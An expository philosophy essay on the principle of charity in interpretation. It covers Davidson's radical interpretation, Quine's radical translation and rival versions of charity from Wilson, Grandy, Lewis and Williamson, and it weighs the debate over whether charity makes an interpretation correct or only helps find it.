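# The Principle of Charity, and Whether an Interpretation of a Mind Can Be Right Without Being the Only Right One

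## Interpreting someone from scratch

Under the principle of charity, anyone who wants to work out what another person believes, wants and means has to find that person largely right about the world and largely rational. The principle belongs to the philosophy of language and the philosophy of mind, and its best-known defender is the American philosopher Donald Davidson (1917–2003). Davidson held that charity is part of what makes an interpretation correct, and not just a courtesy owed to people before attacking their arguments. He also held that several different interpretations of one person can be equally correct without interpretation becoming a matter of taste.

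An interpretation, in this sense, assigns beliefs and desires to a subject and meanings to her words, all together. People interpret each other all day and rarely notice, because they share a language and most of their opinions with whoever they are talking to. Philosophers imagine interpreting someone without those aids to see what interpretation depends on.

### Attitudes and their contents

An attitude, here, is any mental state whose content can be stated by a sentence following the word "that". Believing, hoping and fearing that it will rain are three attitudes with the same content, "it will rain".

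A belief report conveys how the subject takes things to be, and under which description she thinks of them. "Anna believes that the bank is open" can be true when the bank is closed. A girl may believe that Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn* without believing that Samuel Clemens did, although Twain was Clemens. What someone does without speaking seldom shows this much about her beliefs. The girl would pull the novel off the shelf with the same movement whichever name she had in mind.

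Speech distinguishes between beliefs far more finely, and the obvious way to find out which belief she has is to ask her. But her answer helps only someone who understands it. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued that we can't know what a person means without knowing a good deal of what he believes, or know in any detail what he believes without knowing what he means. Someone who asserts that perseverance keeps honor bright must intentionally represent himself as believing it, so we can't interpret the noise he makes as that assertion without already crediting him with some quite specific beliefs and intentions. Yet it is hard to see how we could credit him with a belief that specific except by understanding his words.

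### The ketch and the yawl

Davidson gives the example of a ketch sailing past while your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls both have two masts, with the shorter one towards the stern, and sailors tell them apart by where that mast stands relative to the rudder. There are two natural explanations for why your companion called the ketch a yawl.

Your friend may use "yawl" as other people do but have misjudged the position of the mast, so that he falsely believes the boat is a yawl. Or he may have seen the mast perfectly well and use "yawl" to mean a ketch, in which case he correctly believes the boat is a ketch. The meaning from one account cannot be combined with the belief from the other. If "yawl" is his word for a ketch and he believes the boat is a yawl, he has no reason to say what he said. If he uses the word in the ordinary way and believes the boat is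 a ketch, he is not speaking sincerely. Choosing a meaning for the word therefore also means choosing a belief that fits it. Other pairs would fit too. For example, he might call every two-masted boat a yawl and believe only that this one has two masts.

Davidson thought the second account was more plausible if the friend had good eyesight and a clear view. He observed that listeners constantly reinterpret a word here and there so that they can attribute reasonable beliefs to the speaker. A listener can also look for more evidence, for instance by pointing to a real yawl and asking the friend what it is. The reply will be another sentence that the friend holds true, and the listener will again have to assign a meaning to the sentence and a matching belief to the friend.

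Davidson described holding a sentence true as "the vector of two forces". In mechanics, many different pairs of forces add up to the same resultant, so someone who measures only the resultant cannot recover the pair. Similarly, a speaker accepts a sentence because of both what it means as he uses it and what he believes, but the listener observes only that he accepts it. This causes little trouble on the quayside because the listener takes everything else for granted, such as that "look" means look, that "handsome" is praise, and that her friend has noticed a boat at all. An interpreter who starts from scratch cannot assume any of these things.

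### Quine's field linguist

The method of interpreting someone from scratch comes from Davidson's teacher, W. V. O. Quine. In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) imagined a linguist who tries to translate a completely unknown language without an interpreter's help, a task he called radical translation. In a passage that Dolan (1967) quotes, Quine describes her data as the speaker's observable behaviour, including speech, and the forces she sees acting on the surface of his body.

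A linguist interpreting a language from scratch begins with remarks about what is in view. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* gives an example in which a rabbit scurries by, a local man says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Lo, a rabbit" as a guess. Suppose she has also worked out which of his words express yes and no. She can then test her guess by asking "Gavagai?" when other animals appear. He assents when she asks about a rabbit of a different colour and dissents when she asks about an owl.

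Quine turned this into a definition. He defines a stimulation as a pattern of light falling on the eye over a short stretch of time, with the other senses included in the same way. A stimulation belongs to the *affirmative stimulus meaning* of a sentence, for a given speaker at a given date, if it would switch his verdict from no to yes, meaning that he would dissent from the sentence after some other stimulation and then assent if this one followed. The *negative stimulus meaning* is the class of stimulations that would switch him from yes to no, and the stimulus meaning of the sentence is the pair of these two classes. Many stimulations, such as a glimpse too poor for any verdict, belong to neither class. Stimulus meaning depends on what the speaker would do if prompted, so the linguist has to estimate it from samples, much as one estimates whether a substance is soluble.

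Quine showed that the stimulus meanings of two sentences will not quite match even in the easiest case, which makes it hard to use a match as the test of whether they mean the same. His example is a local rabbit-fly, which the linguist has never heard of and which people can recognise from some way off by its long wings and erratic flight. A speaker who sees the fly hovering over a blur in the grass assents to "Gavagai?", but the linguist, who has seen the same blur and the same fly, would not assent to "Rabbit?". We might explain this by saying that the two sentences mean the same and the speaker merely knows more about rabbits. Quine replied that no experiment could distinguish this from a slight change in what "Gavagai" meant when people learned about the fly. He argued that speakers' dispositions contain worldly knowledge "in a solution which there is no precipitating", and that even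 a complete history of how the knowledge spread would not settle the question, since meaning can shift along with knowledge.

The linguist faces the same problem with a whole community that the yawl example raised for one speaker. She settles for an approximate match, translating "Gavagai" as "Rabbit" because the two stimulus meanings overwhelmingly coincide, and she attributes the remaining discrepancies to interference that she hopes to explain later. Quine admitted that she also relies on a natural expectation that any people in rabbit country will have some short expression for rabbits. That expectation is an assumption about the speakers that she did not get from their assents.

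### From translation to a theory of truth

Davidson adapted Quine's scenario and called the result radical interpretation, in a 1973 paper of that title, which a post on The Philosophy Forum, *Davidson: Radical Interpretation*, follows page by page. His example is a man called Kurt who utters the words "Es regnet". What evidence could justify the claim that Kurt has said that it is raining? The same question arises about a neighbour who speaks our own language and utters "It is raining".

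The interpreter may not use Kurt's beliefs, his intentions or the meanings of his words as evidence, because those are what she is trying to find. Davidson let her start from only one attitude, holding a sentence true. She may know which sentences Kurt holds true, and in what circumstances. Holding a sentence true is itself a kind of belief, but Davidson's answer, as Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas report it in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, is that she can know a speaker holds a sentence true without knowing which truth he takes it to express. For example, a visitor who knows no Latin can watch a congregation recite a creed in Latin and know that they hold it true without knowing what it means.

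A remark of Davidson's, which Eelink (2014) places at the front of *Davidson on belief, truth, and the sceptic*, helps explain how she gets from there to meanings. The truth of an utterance depends on just two things, what the words mean and how the world is arranged. Whether Kurt *holds* a sentence true depends on what the words mean and how he *believes* the world is arranged. If his beliefs about the weather are mostly true, then "Es regnet" will mostly be true when he holds it true, and the interpreter can observe those circumstances by looking out of the window. She assumes that his beliefs are mostly true and works out on that basis what his words mean. Davidson argued that she has no other way to begin. This assumption is the principle of charity, though its defenders differ over how much agreement it requires, and of what kind.

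What she has to produce is also different from what Quine's linguist produces. A translation manual pairs sentences with sentences, and a person could learn from one that "Es regnet" goes with "Il pleut" while understanding neither. Davidson wanted a theory that gives each sentence's *truth conditions*, the circumstances in which it is true. Since there is no end to the sentences a speaker can form, nobody could list these one at a time. Davidson, in *Truth and Meaning* (1967), had started from the demand that a theory of meaning show how the meanings of sentences depend on the meanings of words. The logician Alfred Tarski had already shown how to do the corresponding job for truth in formal languages. A fragment for German, close to one in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, needs three axioms:

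- "Schnee" refers to snow.
- "ist weiss" is true of a thing if and only if that thing is white.
- A sentence that consists of a name followed by a predicate is true if and only if the predicate is true of what the name refers to.

These axioms imply that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. A theorem of this form is called a *T-sentence*. If we add an axiom that two sentences joined by "und" make a true sentence if and only if both are true, the theory covers an unlimited number of sentences with a finite number of axioms. The theorem for "Es regnet" has to mention the occasion, because the sentence as uttered by Kurt at a certain time is true if and only if it is raining near him at that time.

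Tarski's test for such a theory, Convention T, required it to entail a T-sentence for every sentence of the language, with a *translation* of that sentence on the right-hand side. The radical interpreter cannot apply this test because she does not yet know what translates what. Davidson therefore reversed Tarski's procedure, which had assumed translation in order to define truth. He took the notion of truth for granted, required only that the T-sentences be true, and hoped to extract translation from the result.

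One objection to the weaker requirement is that it allows wrong interpretations. Snow is white and grass is green, so "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if grass is green, but the German sentence doesn't mean that grass is green. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two replies on Davidson's behalf. The first is that T-sentences must hold as laws, which cover cases that never arise. If grass were green and snow were some other colour, "Schnee ist weiss" would be false in German, so the deviant T-sentence fails as a law. The second is that T-sentences are derived from axioms that also apply to other sentences. If the interpreter derives the deviant T-sentence by making "Schnee" refer to grass, she will misinterpret people who point at a snowdrift and say "Das ist Schnee!" These replies rule out the simple case, but they leave open whether someone could change many axioms at once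 so that the changes cancel out.

### Why no attribution stands alone

Suppose Kurt, indoors, says "Es regnet" while a neighbour's garden hose is spraying his window. The interpreter can keep her T-sentence and treat the remark as an understandable mistake, or she can revise the T-sentence so that "Es regnet" is true if and only if water is striking the window. Both choices fit this one utterance, but each has further consequences. If Kurt made a mistake, he should take the remark back when he sees the hose, provided that he cares about being accurate and understands what he is seeing. If the revision is right, he should stand by the remark. If she revises, the interpreter must also explain what "regnet" contributes to "In Hamburg regnet es", which is not about Kurt's window.

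Philosophers call this feature of interpretation *holism*. Evidence counts for or against one attribution only in combination with many others. Quine held the same about science. When a prediction fails, a physicist can give up the hypothesis or blame the apparatus, and can keep almost any one statement by revising others.

The interpreter can work in an order despite holism. On the forum's account of the 1973 paper, she first looks for the structure of elementary logic in the language, then takes up sentences whose truth shifts with time and place, and leaves the rest for last. This order makes sense because speakers change their verdict on "Es regnet" with the weather, so she can correlate the two, whereas a German physicist holds "Atoms have nuclei" true whatever the weather. She can interpret a sentence like that only through words that also occur in other sentences. Once a T-sentence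 gives her the truth conditions of a sentence that Kurt sincerely holds true, she can state what he believes. If that belief strikes her as absurd, she has a reason to recheck the T-sentence.

*Davidson's philosophy of language of the field linguist* treats radical interpretation as an abstraction from fieldwork, meant to clarify what we understand when we understand our own language. Davidson was not describing how people learn a language, and hardly anyone learns one this way. Radical interpretation could fail even to clarify our understanding, since *Meaning, Truth and Interpretation* argues that the limits on the interpreter's data prevent her from reaching her goal. The force of this objection depends on whether there are facts about meaning that behaviour cannot show. Quine, as quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held that linguistic meaning contains nothing beyond what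 overt behaviour in observable circumstances can show. On that view, when all the behaviour fits two interpretations, the choice between them is not a choice between a truth and an error. Someone who thinks there are further facts, perhaps in the speaker's brain, will say that the interpreter has failed to discover them.

So the procedure leaves two questions open. The first is what makes an interpretation of Kurt right. Charity may be only the interpreter's way of finding out what Kurt already believed, or his having those beliefs may consist in his being interpretable that way. The second is whether only one interpretation can be right, since an equally careful interpreter with the same evidence might assign different meanings to his words and different beliefs to match.

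## What the principle of charity requires, and its rival versions

An interpreter who assumes that Kurt's beliefs are mostly true will eventually find that no interpretation makes all of them true. She then has to choose which mistakes to attribute to him. Philosophers have proposed several rules for making this choice, most of them called principles of charity, and interpreters who follow different rules sometimes attribute different beliefs to the same person.

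### Making the most statements true

The name comes from Neil Wilson, who gave it to a rule about proper names in *Substances without Substrata* (1959). Wilson wanted to know how a name comes to refer to one thing and not another, and he thought the best approach was to ask how we would discover whom a speaker is using a name for. In his example, a man called Charles makes five assertions:

1. Caesar conquered Gaul.
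2. Caesar crossed the Rubicon.
3. Caesar died at the hands of assassins on the Ides of March.
4. Caesar could not stop using the ablative absolute, a construction in Latin grammar.
5. Caesar had Boudica for a wife.

We understand the rest of Charles's vocabulary but know no Roman history. Wilson has us examine every individual in the universe and select the one who makes the most of Charles's statements true. Julius Caesar makes the first four true. Prasutagus, a king of the Iceni and Boudica's husband (Delamarre, *Prasutagus*), makes only the fifth true. A soldier who followed Caesar into Italy makes only the second true. The name therefore refers to Julius Caesar, and Charles is wrong about Caesar's wife.

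This count leaves out why Charles says what he says. Siantonas (2023), in *Knowledge and Content*, points out that as a boy Charles might have memorised eight sentences about Caesar, half of them false, and later forgotten most of the false ones by luck. Wilson's rule would treat him the same as a historian who had made one mistake.

The rule also doesn't imply that people are mostly right. Jackman (2003), in *Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief*, imagines someone with fifteen beliefs about Aristotle, of which seven are true of a certain man and no more than six are true of anyone else. The name refers to that man, although eight of the fifteen beliefs are false. An interpretation can therefore give a speaker as many true beliefs as possible without making most of his beliefs true. Conversely, many interpretations might make most of his beliefs true, but only a few of those would make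 as many true as possible.

Wilson's rule could not get a radical interpreter started. It covers only names, and it assumes that she already understands "conquered Gaul".

### Avoiding silly translations

Quine cited Wilson in a footnote to *Word and Object*, but his own advice was about recognising bad translations. Once his field linguist can tell yes from no, she can look for the logical words. She translates a word as "not" if adding it to a sentence always turns the speakers' assent into dissent. She translates a word as "and" if speakers assent to two sentences joined by it when they assent to both, and dissent from the pair when they dissent from either. Suppose she has translated "ko" as "and", and then finds people assenting to a pair of sentences joined by "ko" while dissenting from the second sentence on its own. Quine thought it much more likely that she had mistranslated "ko",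 which perhaps meant "or", than that the whole community reasoned absurdly. In his words, "one's interlocutor's silliness, beyond a certain point, is less likely than bad translation".

Siantonas compares Quine's reasoning with David Hume's argument about miracles. Hume held that false testimony is always more likely than the miracle it reports, and Quine likewise accepts the less unlikely of two possibilities. The reasoning also applies outside logic, so a linguist should distrust a translation that implies people regularly mistake night for day.

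In *Philosophy of Logic* (1970), Quine condensed the advice into the maxim "Save the obvious". He calls a sentence obvious if nearly everyone in the community will assent to it without hesitation. Some sentences are obvious at any time, like "1 + 1 = 2", and others only in certain circumstances, like "It is raining" when it is raining. The linguist should translate sentences that are obvious to the speakers into English sentences that are true, and preferably obvious too.

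Quine limited the errors a translator may attribute, whereas Wilson sought as many truths as possible. A community might blame marsh fever on bad air, as European doctors did for centuries. This belief is false but not silly, so Quine's maxim gives the linguist no reason to retranslate. Wilson's rule, if we extend it from names to the whole vocabulary, would favour taking their phrase for the bad air to mean mosquitoes, provided that this made more of their sentences true than it made false. Jackman adds that the two approaches can conflict directly, because maximising truth may require sacrificing an obvious truth to save enough truths that are not obvious.

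### Consistent, and right about what is in view

Davidson needed a principle that would cover a whole language and the speaker's beliefs together. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides what he required into two principles:

- *Coherence*: the interpreter finds the speaker's attitudes largely consistent and his reasoning largely in accordance with logic.
- *Correspondence*: she takes his beliefs to be largely true of the things that cause them, which in practice means assuming that he believes what she would believe in his position.

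Correspondence matters most for remarks about things in plain view, because there the interpreter can see what is prompting the speaker.

A person can do well on one requirement and badly on the other. If a woman's watch stopped an hour ago, her beliefs about the time, the trains she can still catch and the shops still open may be consistent but all false. A man may know when a shop shuts and know that it is now later than that, yet still set off expecting to buy milk there.

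The interpreter needs both requirements from the beginning. She needs coherence to pick out words like "und" and "nicht", and correspondence to rule out interpreting everything Kurt says about the weather as a consistent story about the weather in some other town.

Jackman thinks Davidson blurred an important difference by combining Wilson's rule with assumptions about rationality. Wilson's rule starts from sentences that the speaker holds true and helps us assign meanings to them. Assumptions about rationality also help us decide which sentences he holds true. If Kurt grins, says "Es regnet" and leaves his umbrella at home, he may well be joking, and then the interpreter has no reason to look for a meaning that makes his words true.

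### Why nobody can count true beliefs

In *Radical Interpretation*, Davidson first asked the interpreter to maximise agreement, which meant making the speaker, Kurt, right as often as possible, as far as she could tell. Later in the same paper he wrote of optimising agreement instead. The change was needed partly because every belief brings countless others with it, so there is no total to maximise and a simple count cannot rank two interpretations. Jackman gives the example of someone who believes that John has exactly three dogs, and who is therefore also committed to John having more than one, more than two, fewer than four, and so on.

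Beliefs also differ in how much they matter to the person who holds them. Jackman therefore weighs beliefs instead of counting them. One belief is more *entrenched* than another if the person would keep the first and give up the second on learning that one of them was false. Suppose water drips from an air conditioner onto a man in the street, and he says "It is raining". We could make his remark true by interpreting "rain" to include such drips. But as soon as he looked up, he would take back the remark and keep his belief that rain doesn't come from air conditioners. To make the more entrenched belief true, we have to treat the remark as a mistake.

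Weighing beliefs does not always give a definite result. Jackman accepts that someone might be disposed to give up belief A to keep B, B to keep C, and C to keep A, in which case it may be indeterminate how much weight each belief has.

Some mistakes are also easier to understand than others. Anyone sitting indoors might mistake the spray of a garden hose for rain, and Kurt may have done so. The interpreter can attribute that mistake to him and still take "Es regnet" to mean that it is raining. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore calls talk of maximising agreement misleading. The interpreter uses whatever she knows about the speaker's history and psychology, and attributes a false belief when that is the more reasonable choice.

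Davidson still gave truth a special place, because he thought we can identify what a mistake is about only if we find the speaker right about many related things. If someone says there is milk in the fridge, but we can't credit him with believing that fridges are cold, we have less reason to think he means a fridge. In *Thought and Talk* (1975), Davidson even suggested that perhaps nobody ever really believed the earth was flat, since people so wrong about it may not have been thinking about the earth.

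Siantonas replies that Aristotle argued against philosophers who held that the earth is flat, among them Anaximenes and Democritus. The view was not especially unreasonable until people had evidence such as the different stars visible from distant places. This reply seems right, and it counts against judging interpretations mainly by how many true beliefs they attribute. The ancient flat-earther is puzzling only if we judge by that standard rather than by what he had reason to believe.

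### Expecting ordinary mistakes

Richard Grandy allowed for reasonable error in *Reference, Meaning, and Belief* (1973). He held that we translate people mainly to predict their behaviour, which we do by inferring their beliefs and desires from what they say. Since we can't observe anyone's attitudes directly, we use our own as a model and consider what we would think, say and do in the other person's position. Grandy called this the *principle of humanity*. An interpreter who follows it attributes the attitudes she would expect a person to have in the subject's circumstances, including any false beliefs.

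Grandy thought a translation was useless if it connected someone's beliefs and desires in a way too bizarre for us to follow. Siantonas illustrates this with a man who, according to our translation, wants to dance with an abacus and believes that doing so will halve Leeds United's shots on goal. We can't tell whether he wants the team to win, or what he will do next. A bridegroom who wants to dance with his bride but thinks he will look clumsy is much easier to predict, because we know how we would settle the same conflict.

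In Grandy's test case, Paul has just arrived at a party and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." He is looking at a man who is not a philosopher. A philosopher is drinking a martini in the garden, where Paul can't see him. If we wanted only to interpret Paul's remark as true, we would take him to be talking about the man in the garden. This reading is most tempting if the man in view is drinking water from a martini glass and the philosopher has the only martini, because Paul's description then fits only the philosopher.

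Still, Paul is surely talking about the man in front of him. In his place, we would have no thoughts about a stranger in the garden, but we might easily misjudge a man we were looking at. Grandy added that we expect people's beliefs to be causally connected to the things they are about, and Paul has no such connection to the man in the garden.

Jackman reports that Alvin Goldman found the principle of charity implausible because we often have no trouble attributing inconsistent beliefs to people, who regularly fail to see what follows from their beliefs. The principle of humanity avoids this objection, since we know from our own experience how easily we overlook a contradiction.

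It is less clear how much of the other person's situation we should imagine ourselves in. If we imagine only standing where a colour-blind man stands, we will credit him with beliefs about shades he can't distinguish. If we also imagine having his eyes, his upbringing and everything he has ever heard, we come close to assuming the beliefs we set out to discover.

### Reasons and knowledge

David Lewis gave a paper of 1974 the same title as Davidson's, *Radical Interpretation*, and asked what fixes the beliefs, desires and language of a man called Karl. Three of his constraints bear on charity:

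- *Charity*: Karl believes what he ought to believe and desires what he ought to desire.
- *Rationalization*: Karl's beliefs and desires give him reasons for what he does.
- *Truthfulness*: Karl's language is one in which he generally says only what he believes to be true.

Lewis used what Karl "ought" to believe to mean roughly what we believe, or would have believed in Karl's place, which is why Jackman considers Lewis's view close to Grandy's.

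Rationalization would be too weak a constraint on interpretation without charity. Suppose Karl walks into a café and orders a panini. We can explain his order by saying he wants a panini and believes the café sells them. We could also say he wants a mug of mud and believes asking for a panini will get him one. Both explanations give him a reason to order. Charity excludes the second, because a mug of mud is not something Karl ought to want and he has no evidence that the café would serve him one.

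Lewis applied charity to Karl's attitudes, then worked out his language from them by assuming he is truthful, whereas Davidson's interpreter begins with sentences that Kurt holds true. By 1994 Lewis had become stricter, requiring that Karl's beliefs be rational given what he has perceived and that even his starting assumptions be sensible. If Karl sees a rabbit where he expected none, he should conclude that rabbits live there after all. He should not have started out so sure there were none that he now infers this one fell out of a plane.

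This stricter demand separates Lewis from Grandy. Suppose a gambler has just seen a fair coin land heads five times and bets heavily on tails. Under Grandy's principle of humanity, we can say straight away that he thinks tails is due, since people often think so. Lewis's later principle counts that belief against the interpretation, and we should accept the interpretation only if every alternative makes the gambler even less reasonable.

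Interpreting people as reasonable and interpreting them as right differ most when people's experience misleads them about everything. In 1986 Colin McGinn considered a brain in a vat, wired to a machine that stimulates it as a body would. The brain says "There is a round red thing before me" whenever an electrode sends a certain voltage into its occipital lobe. McGinn argued that on Davidson's method this sentence is true if and only if the electrode is sending the voltage, so the brain is right every time it speaks.

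McGinn found Davidson's verdict hard to believe, since a twin brain in an ordinary body could be in exactly the same states and be thinking about round red things. He proposed that we work out what experiences a subject has and assume that the subject generally trusts them. The brain in the vat then has a false belief about a round red thing. Anyone who keeps Davidson's verdict has to accept that the two brains have completely different thoughts even though they are exactly the same inside.

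Timothy Williamson (2007) proposed a different standard. In his view, as Siantonas states it, the correct interpretation of a person is the one on which she knows the most. Williamson holds that someone knows a thing only if it is true and she could not easily have been mistaken about it. Suppose a woman mistakes a screen that shows weather at random for a window. The screen shows rain, so she believes that it is raining, and it happens to be raining. Her belief is true, and reasonable given what she sees, but she doesn't know that it is raining, because the screen could just as easily have shown sunshine. An interpretation that credits her with this belief does better by the standards of truth and reasonableness, but not by Williamson's. If the screen shows rain on a dry day, crediting her with the belief does better only by the standard of reasonableness.

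Siantonas reports cases from M. G. F. Martin and Aidan McGlynn which suggest that maximising knowledge sometimes does not settle which interpretation is right when we would expect a clear answer. He recommends instead that we interpret people as having the habits of thought best suited to gaining knowledge. For example, a traveller who reads the timetable boards will usually know more about the trains than one who eavesdrops on the station staff. So, all else being equal, we should interpret someone as believing the boards, even on a day when the boards are wrong.

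### One remark at a party

Paul's remark shows how the versions compare. In this example, the man in view is drinking water from a martini glass, and the philosopher in the garden has the only martini at the party. Wilson's rule applies only to names, so it must be extended to cover a description like "the man with a martini".

| Version | What the interpreter tries to do | Whom Paul is talking about |
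|---|---|---|
| Wilson, extended to descriptions | Make the largest number of statements true | The man in the garden |
| Wilson's rule with Jackman's weighting | Save the beliefs that Paul would be slowest to give up | The man in view |
| Quine | Avoid attributing startling errors | Either man |
| Davidson, maximising agreement | Make Paul right as often as possible | The man in the garden, on this remark alone |
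| Davidson, optimising agreement | Make Paul coherent and largely right, allowing for understandable mistakes | The man in view |
| Grandy | Attribute what we would think in Paul's place | The man in view |
| Lewis | Attribute beliefs that Paul's evidence supports | The man in view |
| Williamson | Attribute as much knowledge as possible | The man in view |

Quine's maxim does not decide between the two readings, because neither makes Paul silly. Taking water for a martini, or a stranger for a philosopher, is an ordinary mistake.

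Williamson's verdict depends on what else Paul knows, because the remark itself expresses no knowledge on either reading. The claim that the man is a philosopher is false of the man in view, and it would be no better than a lucky guess about the man outside. But if Paul means the man in view, he knows plenty of other things about him, such as that he is standing there with a glass in his hand.

The case is less damaging to the search for truth than it first appears, because charity favours the man in the garden only if we consider a single sentence. Suppose we ask Paul whether the man with a martini is indoors, and whether he can see him. Paul says yes to both, which is true of the man in view and false of the man outside. Taking Paul to mean the man in view now makes two of his three statements true, while taking him to mean the man outside makes only one true. Jackman defends charity in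 much this way, by insisting that we apply it to everything a speaker is committed to, including things he has never put into words. His defence works for Paul, but it depends on including Paul's beliefs about how he came to be thinking of the man, and those beliefs concern the same facts about Paul's situation that Grandy told us to consider.

### The debating rule

People who teach argument use "principle of charity" for a different rule, that we should answer the strongest version of an opponent's argument. Suppose a councillor says the town should close its library because hardly anyone visited in January. Under the debating rule, we might look up the figures for the whole year and reply to the better argument he could have made with them. But none of the philosophers' versions allows us to say that he *meant* the figures for the whole year. He meant January, and an interpreter trying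 to say what he thinks should report his argument as he made it, even though it is weak.

The debating rule is also optional in a way that Davidson's principle is not, because we can ignore it and still understand our opponent. In an interview with the philosopher Ernie Lepore, Davidson called the word "charity" a misnomer, because his principle is a condition for understanding people at all, not a way of being kind to them. He sometimes called it the principle of rational accommodation instead. Even a critic who ridicules the councillor's argument assumes that he is talking about the library, and that he knows it is open in January and people can visit it.

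## Whether charity finds the right interpretation or makes it right

Even if we can't understand other people without charity, they might be less reasonable than we find them. A doctor has to shine a light into an eye to examine the retina, but the inside of the eye was dark before she did. Similarly, an interpreter might have to assume that Kurt is sensible to learn anything about him, even if he isn't.

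### Three claims about charity

A philosopher who defends charity may be making any of three claims:

- *Heuristic*: charity is a useful rule of thumb, because most people are fairly sensible.
- *Epistemic*: nobody could interpret a stranger without charity.
- *Constitutive*: what makes an interpretation of someone correct is that it is the most charitable one that fits the facts about her.

Imagine an island whose inhabitants are wrong about nearly everything, including whether it is raining on them. If charity is only a rule of thumb, it will mislead a visiting linguist, but she might discover her mistake another way, perhaps by studying the islanders' brains. If interpreters cannot do without charity, the islanders may still have their false beliefs, but no linguist will ever find out. If the constitutive claim is true, there could be no such island, because no further fact could make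 an interpretation false once it makes the islanders mostly right and fits everything else about them.

Quine's advice about silly translations needs only the heuristic claim, since he was comparing how likely two mistakes are. Davidson defended the much stronger constitutive claim. Ye (2008), in *The limit of charity and agreement*, doubts that even the epistemic claim holds in general, because most interpretation doesn't involve interpreting a stranger from scratch. A Londoner asking for directions in Leeds already knows what "left" means. Davidson would reply that she must have some justification for thinking that people in Leeds mean the same by it, and that charity is part of that justification.

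The constitutive claim is a form of *interpretationism*, the view that a subject has exactly the attitudes that a correct interpretation assigns to it. Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, examines a strong version that he finds in Davidson and Daniel Dennett. It holds that someone believes something if and only if an ideal human interpreter with suitable information would say that he does, and that we can know this equivalence just by thinking about it. "Ideal" can't simply mean "always right about beliefs", because that would make the claim trivial.

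Byrne points out that such an equivalence leaves open which side explains the other. A flawless proofreader marks a word if and only if it is misspelt, but her marking it doesn't make it misspelt. So to show that charity makes interpretations right, we need an argument about what beliefs are, not only about how good an interpreter could become.

### The argument from the identity of beliefs

Davidson gave one in "Representation and Interpretation", an essay of 1990 collected in Davidson's *Problems of Rationality* (2004). Suppose we are certain that a woman believes Honolulu is west of Tahiti, and she then says something that we could translate as "Tahiti is west of Honolulu". Davidson thought that this translation would probably be wrong, and not because studies show that people seldom contradict themselves. A belief that one island is west of another would not be that belief if it had no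 bearing on which island is further east. We can set out his argument in four steps:

1. What makes a belief the belief it is, and not some other belief, is largely its logical and other relations to the person's other attitudes.
2. A state that breaks too many of these relations is therefore not that belief.
3. If a creature's states broke such relations on a large scale, they would not be beliefs at all.
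4. So any creature that has beliefs is largely rational.

Chess pieces are similar. A bishop is still a bishop if a player once pushes it straight forward by mistake. But if both players move a piece straight forward and sideways for the whole game, it is a rook, even if it looks like a bishop.

If the argument works, nobody could discover by research that believers are largely rational. Davidson accepted that a successful interpreter will find her own norms of reasoning in the person she interprets, but he called this "discovery" an artifact of interpretation. She has to find her subject rational, because otherwise she hasn't identified any thoughts to study. Physicists also rely on norms, such as a preference for simple theories, but they don't have to find those norms in the particles they study.

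The argument supports only the half of charity that concerns coherence. The woman whose watch had stopped had consistent but false beliefs. To show that beliefs must also be largely true, Davidson needed a premise about their causes. He held that nobody can think about stars, squid or sawdust unless the thought traces back in some way to samples of them. This premise helps, but someone who has encountered many squid may still be wrong about most of what squid do.

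The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore attacked the first step in *Holism: A Shopper's Guide* (1992) by asking which relations between beliefs count. Suppose Andy and Sheila both think that Harry is a bachelor, but only Andy thinks that bachelors are lonely. If every relation to other beliefs counts, Andy and Sheila don't share a belief about Harry, and hardly any two people share any belief. If only some relations count, Davidson has to say which, although he shared Quine's doubts that meaning can be separated from knowledge of the world.

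One answer is that no single relation is essential. On Davidson's view, as Lillehammer explains it in *Davidson on Value and Objectivity*, Andy can't think that Harry is a bachelor without thinking that Harry is an unmarried man. But coherence comes in degrees, and the less coherent someone's attitudes are, the less determinate it is what he thinks. Davidson would then not need a list of essential relations, but he could conclude only that believers must be coherent to some unspecified degree.

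A critic can also reject the first step. Fodor held that a thought is about dogs because it causally depends on dogs in the right way. If that is enough, a creature could think about dogs while drawing only absurd conclusions about them. The Honolulu example doesn't refute Fodor, because "east" and "west" are almost interdefinable, and few words are so closely connected. Still, suppose a man says "dog" whenever he sees one, but tries to pour dogs into glasses and asks whether they are divisible by three. Few of us would say he believes there is a dog in front of him, which suggests that Davidson was right about at least the extreme cases.

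### Davidson's evidence and Lewis's

Davidson also argued for the constitutive claim by starting from interpreters. As Goldberg (2012) traces the argument in *Davidson, Dualism, and Truth*, its first premise is that interpreters have to rely on charity. Its second is that a well-placed interpreter could learn everything there is to what people mean and believe. Davidson concluded that all speakers must believe roughly what we would believe in their position. Whether we should accept the second premise depends on what the interpreter is allowed to know.

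Davidson's interpreter has only people's behaviour, their surroundings and the sentences they hold true. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) gave his interpreter every physical fact about Karl, the person she is interpreting. These include the mass and charge of each particle in his body, his entire physical history, and how his behaviour depends on his circumstances, even those that never arise. No human could use so much information, but Lewis used the all-knowing interpreter only to dramatise the question "how do the facts determine these facts?" He wasn't proposing a method for finding out what Karl thinks.

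An example of Byrne's shows why the difference matters. You are walking alone in a forest and glimpse a rabbit sitting still in the grass. You have seen many rabbits before, so you don't react, and you forget it by the end of the walk. You certainly believed for a moment that there was a rabbit ahead. But an interpreter who recorded your every movement couldn't know this, because you would have moved in exactly the same way if you had missed the rabbit. She would need to know that you would have told a rabbit hunter about it if you had met one on the path. Lewis's interpreter knows this, unlike an anthropologist with a notebook.

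Limiting the evidence to what ordinary people can observe is also hard to justify. *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* suggests that Davidson's reason may have been that people communicate what they mean, so others must be able to know it. The paper gives the example of creatures much like us but with the eyes of bees. They would surely have beliefs about ultraviolet colours, which we can't see. An interpreter would need optics to identify those beliefs, and once we let her use optics, we seem to have no principled reason to keep any other facts from her.

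Fodor and Lepore asked why a mind should have to be interpretable from Davidson's evidence. Real field linguists already know a great deal about human languages and psychology. If the linguist Noam Chomsky is right, children are born expecting languages to have a certain kind of grammar. Both may need this help to succeed. If so, people could learn and use a language that Davidson's interpreter, who lacks it, could never work out.

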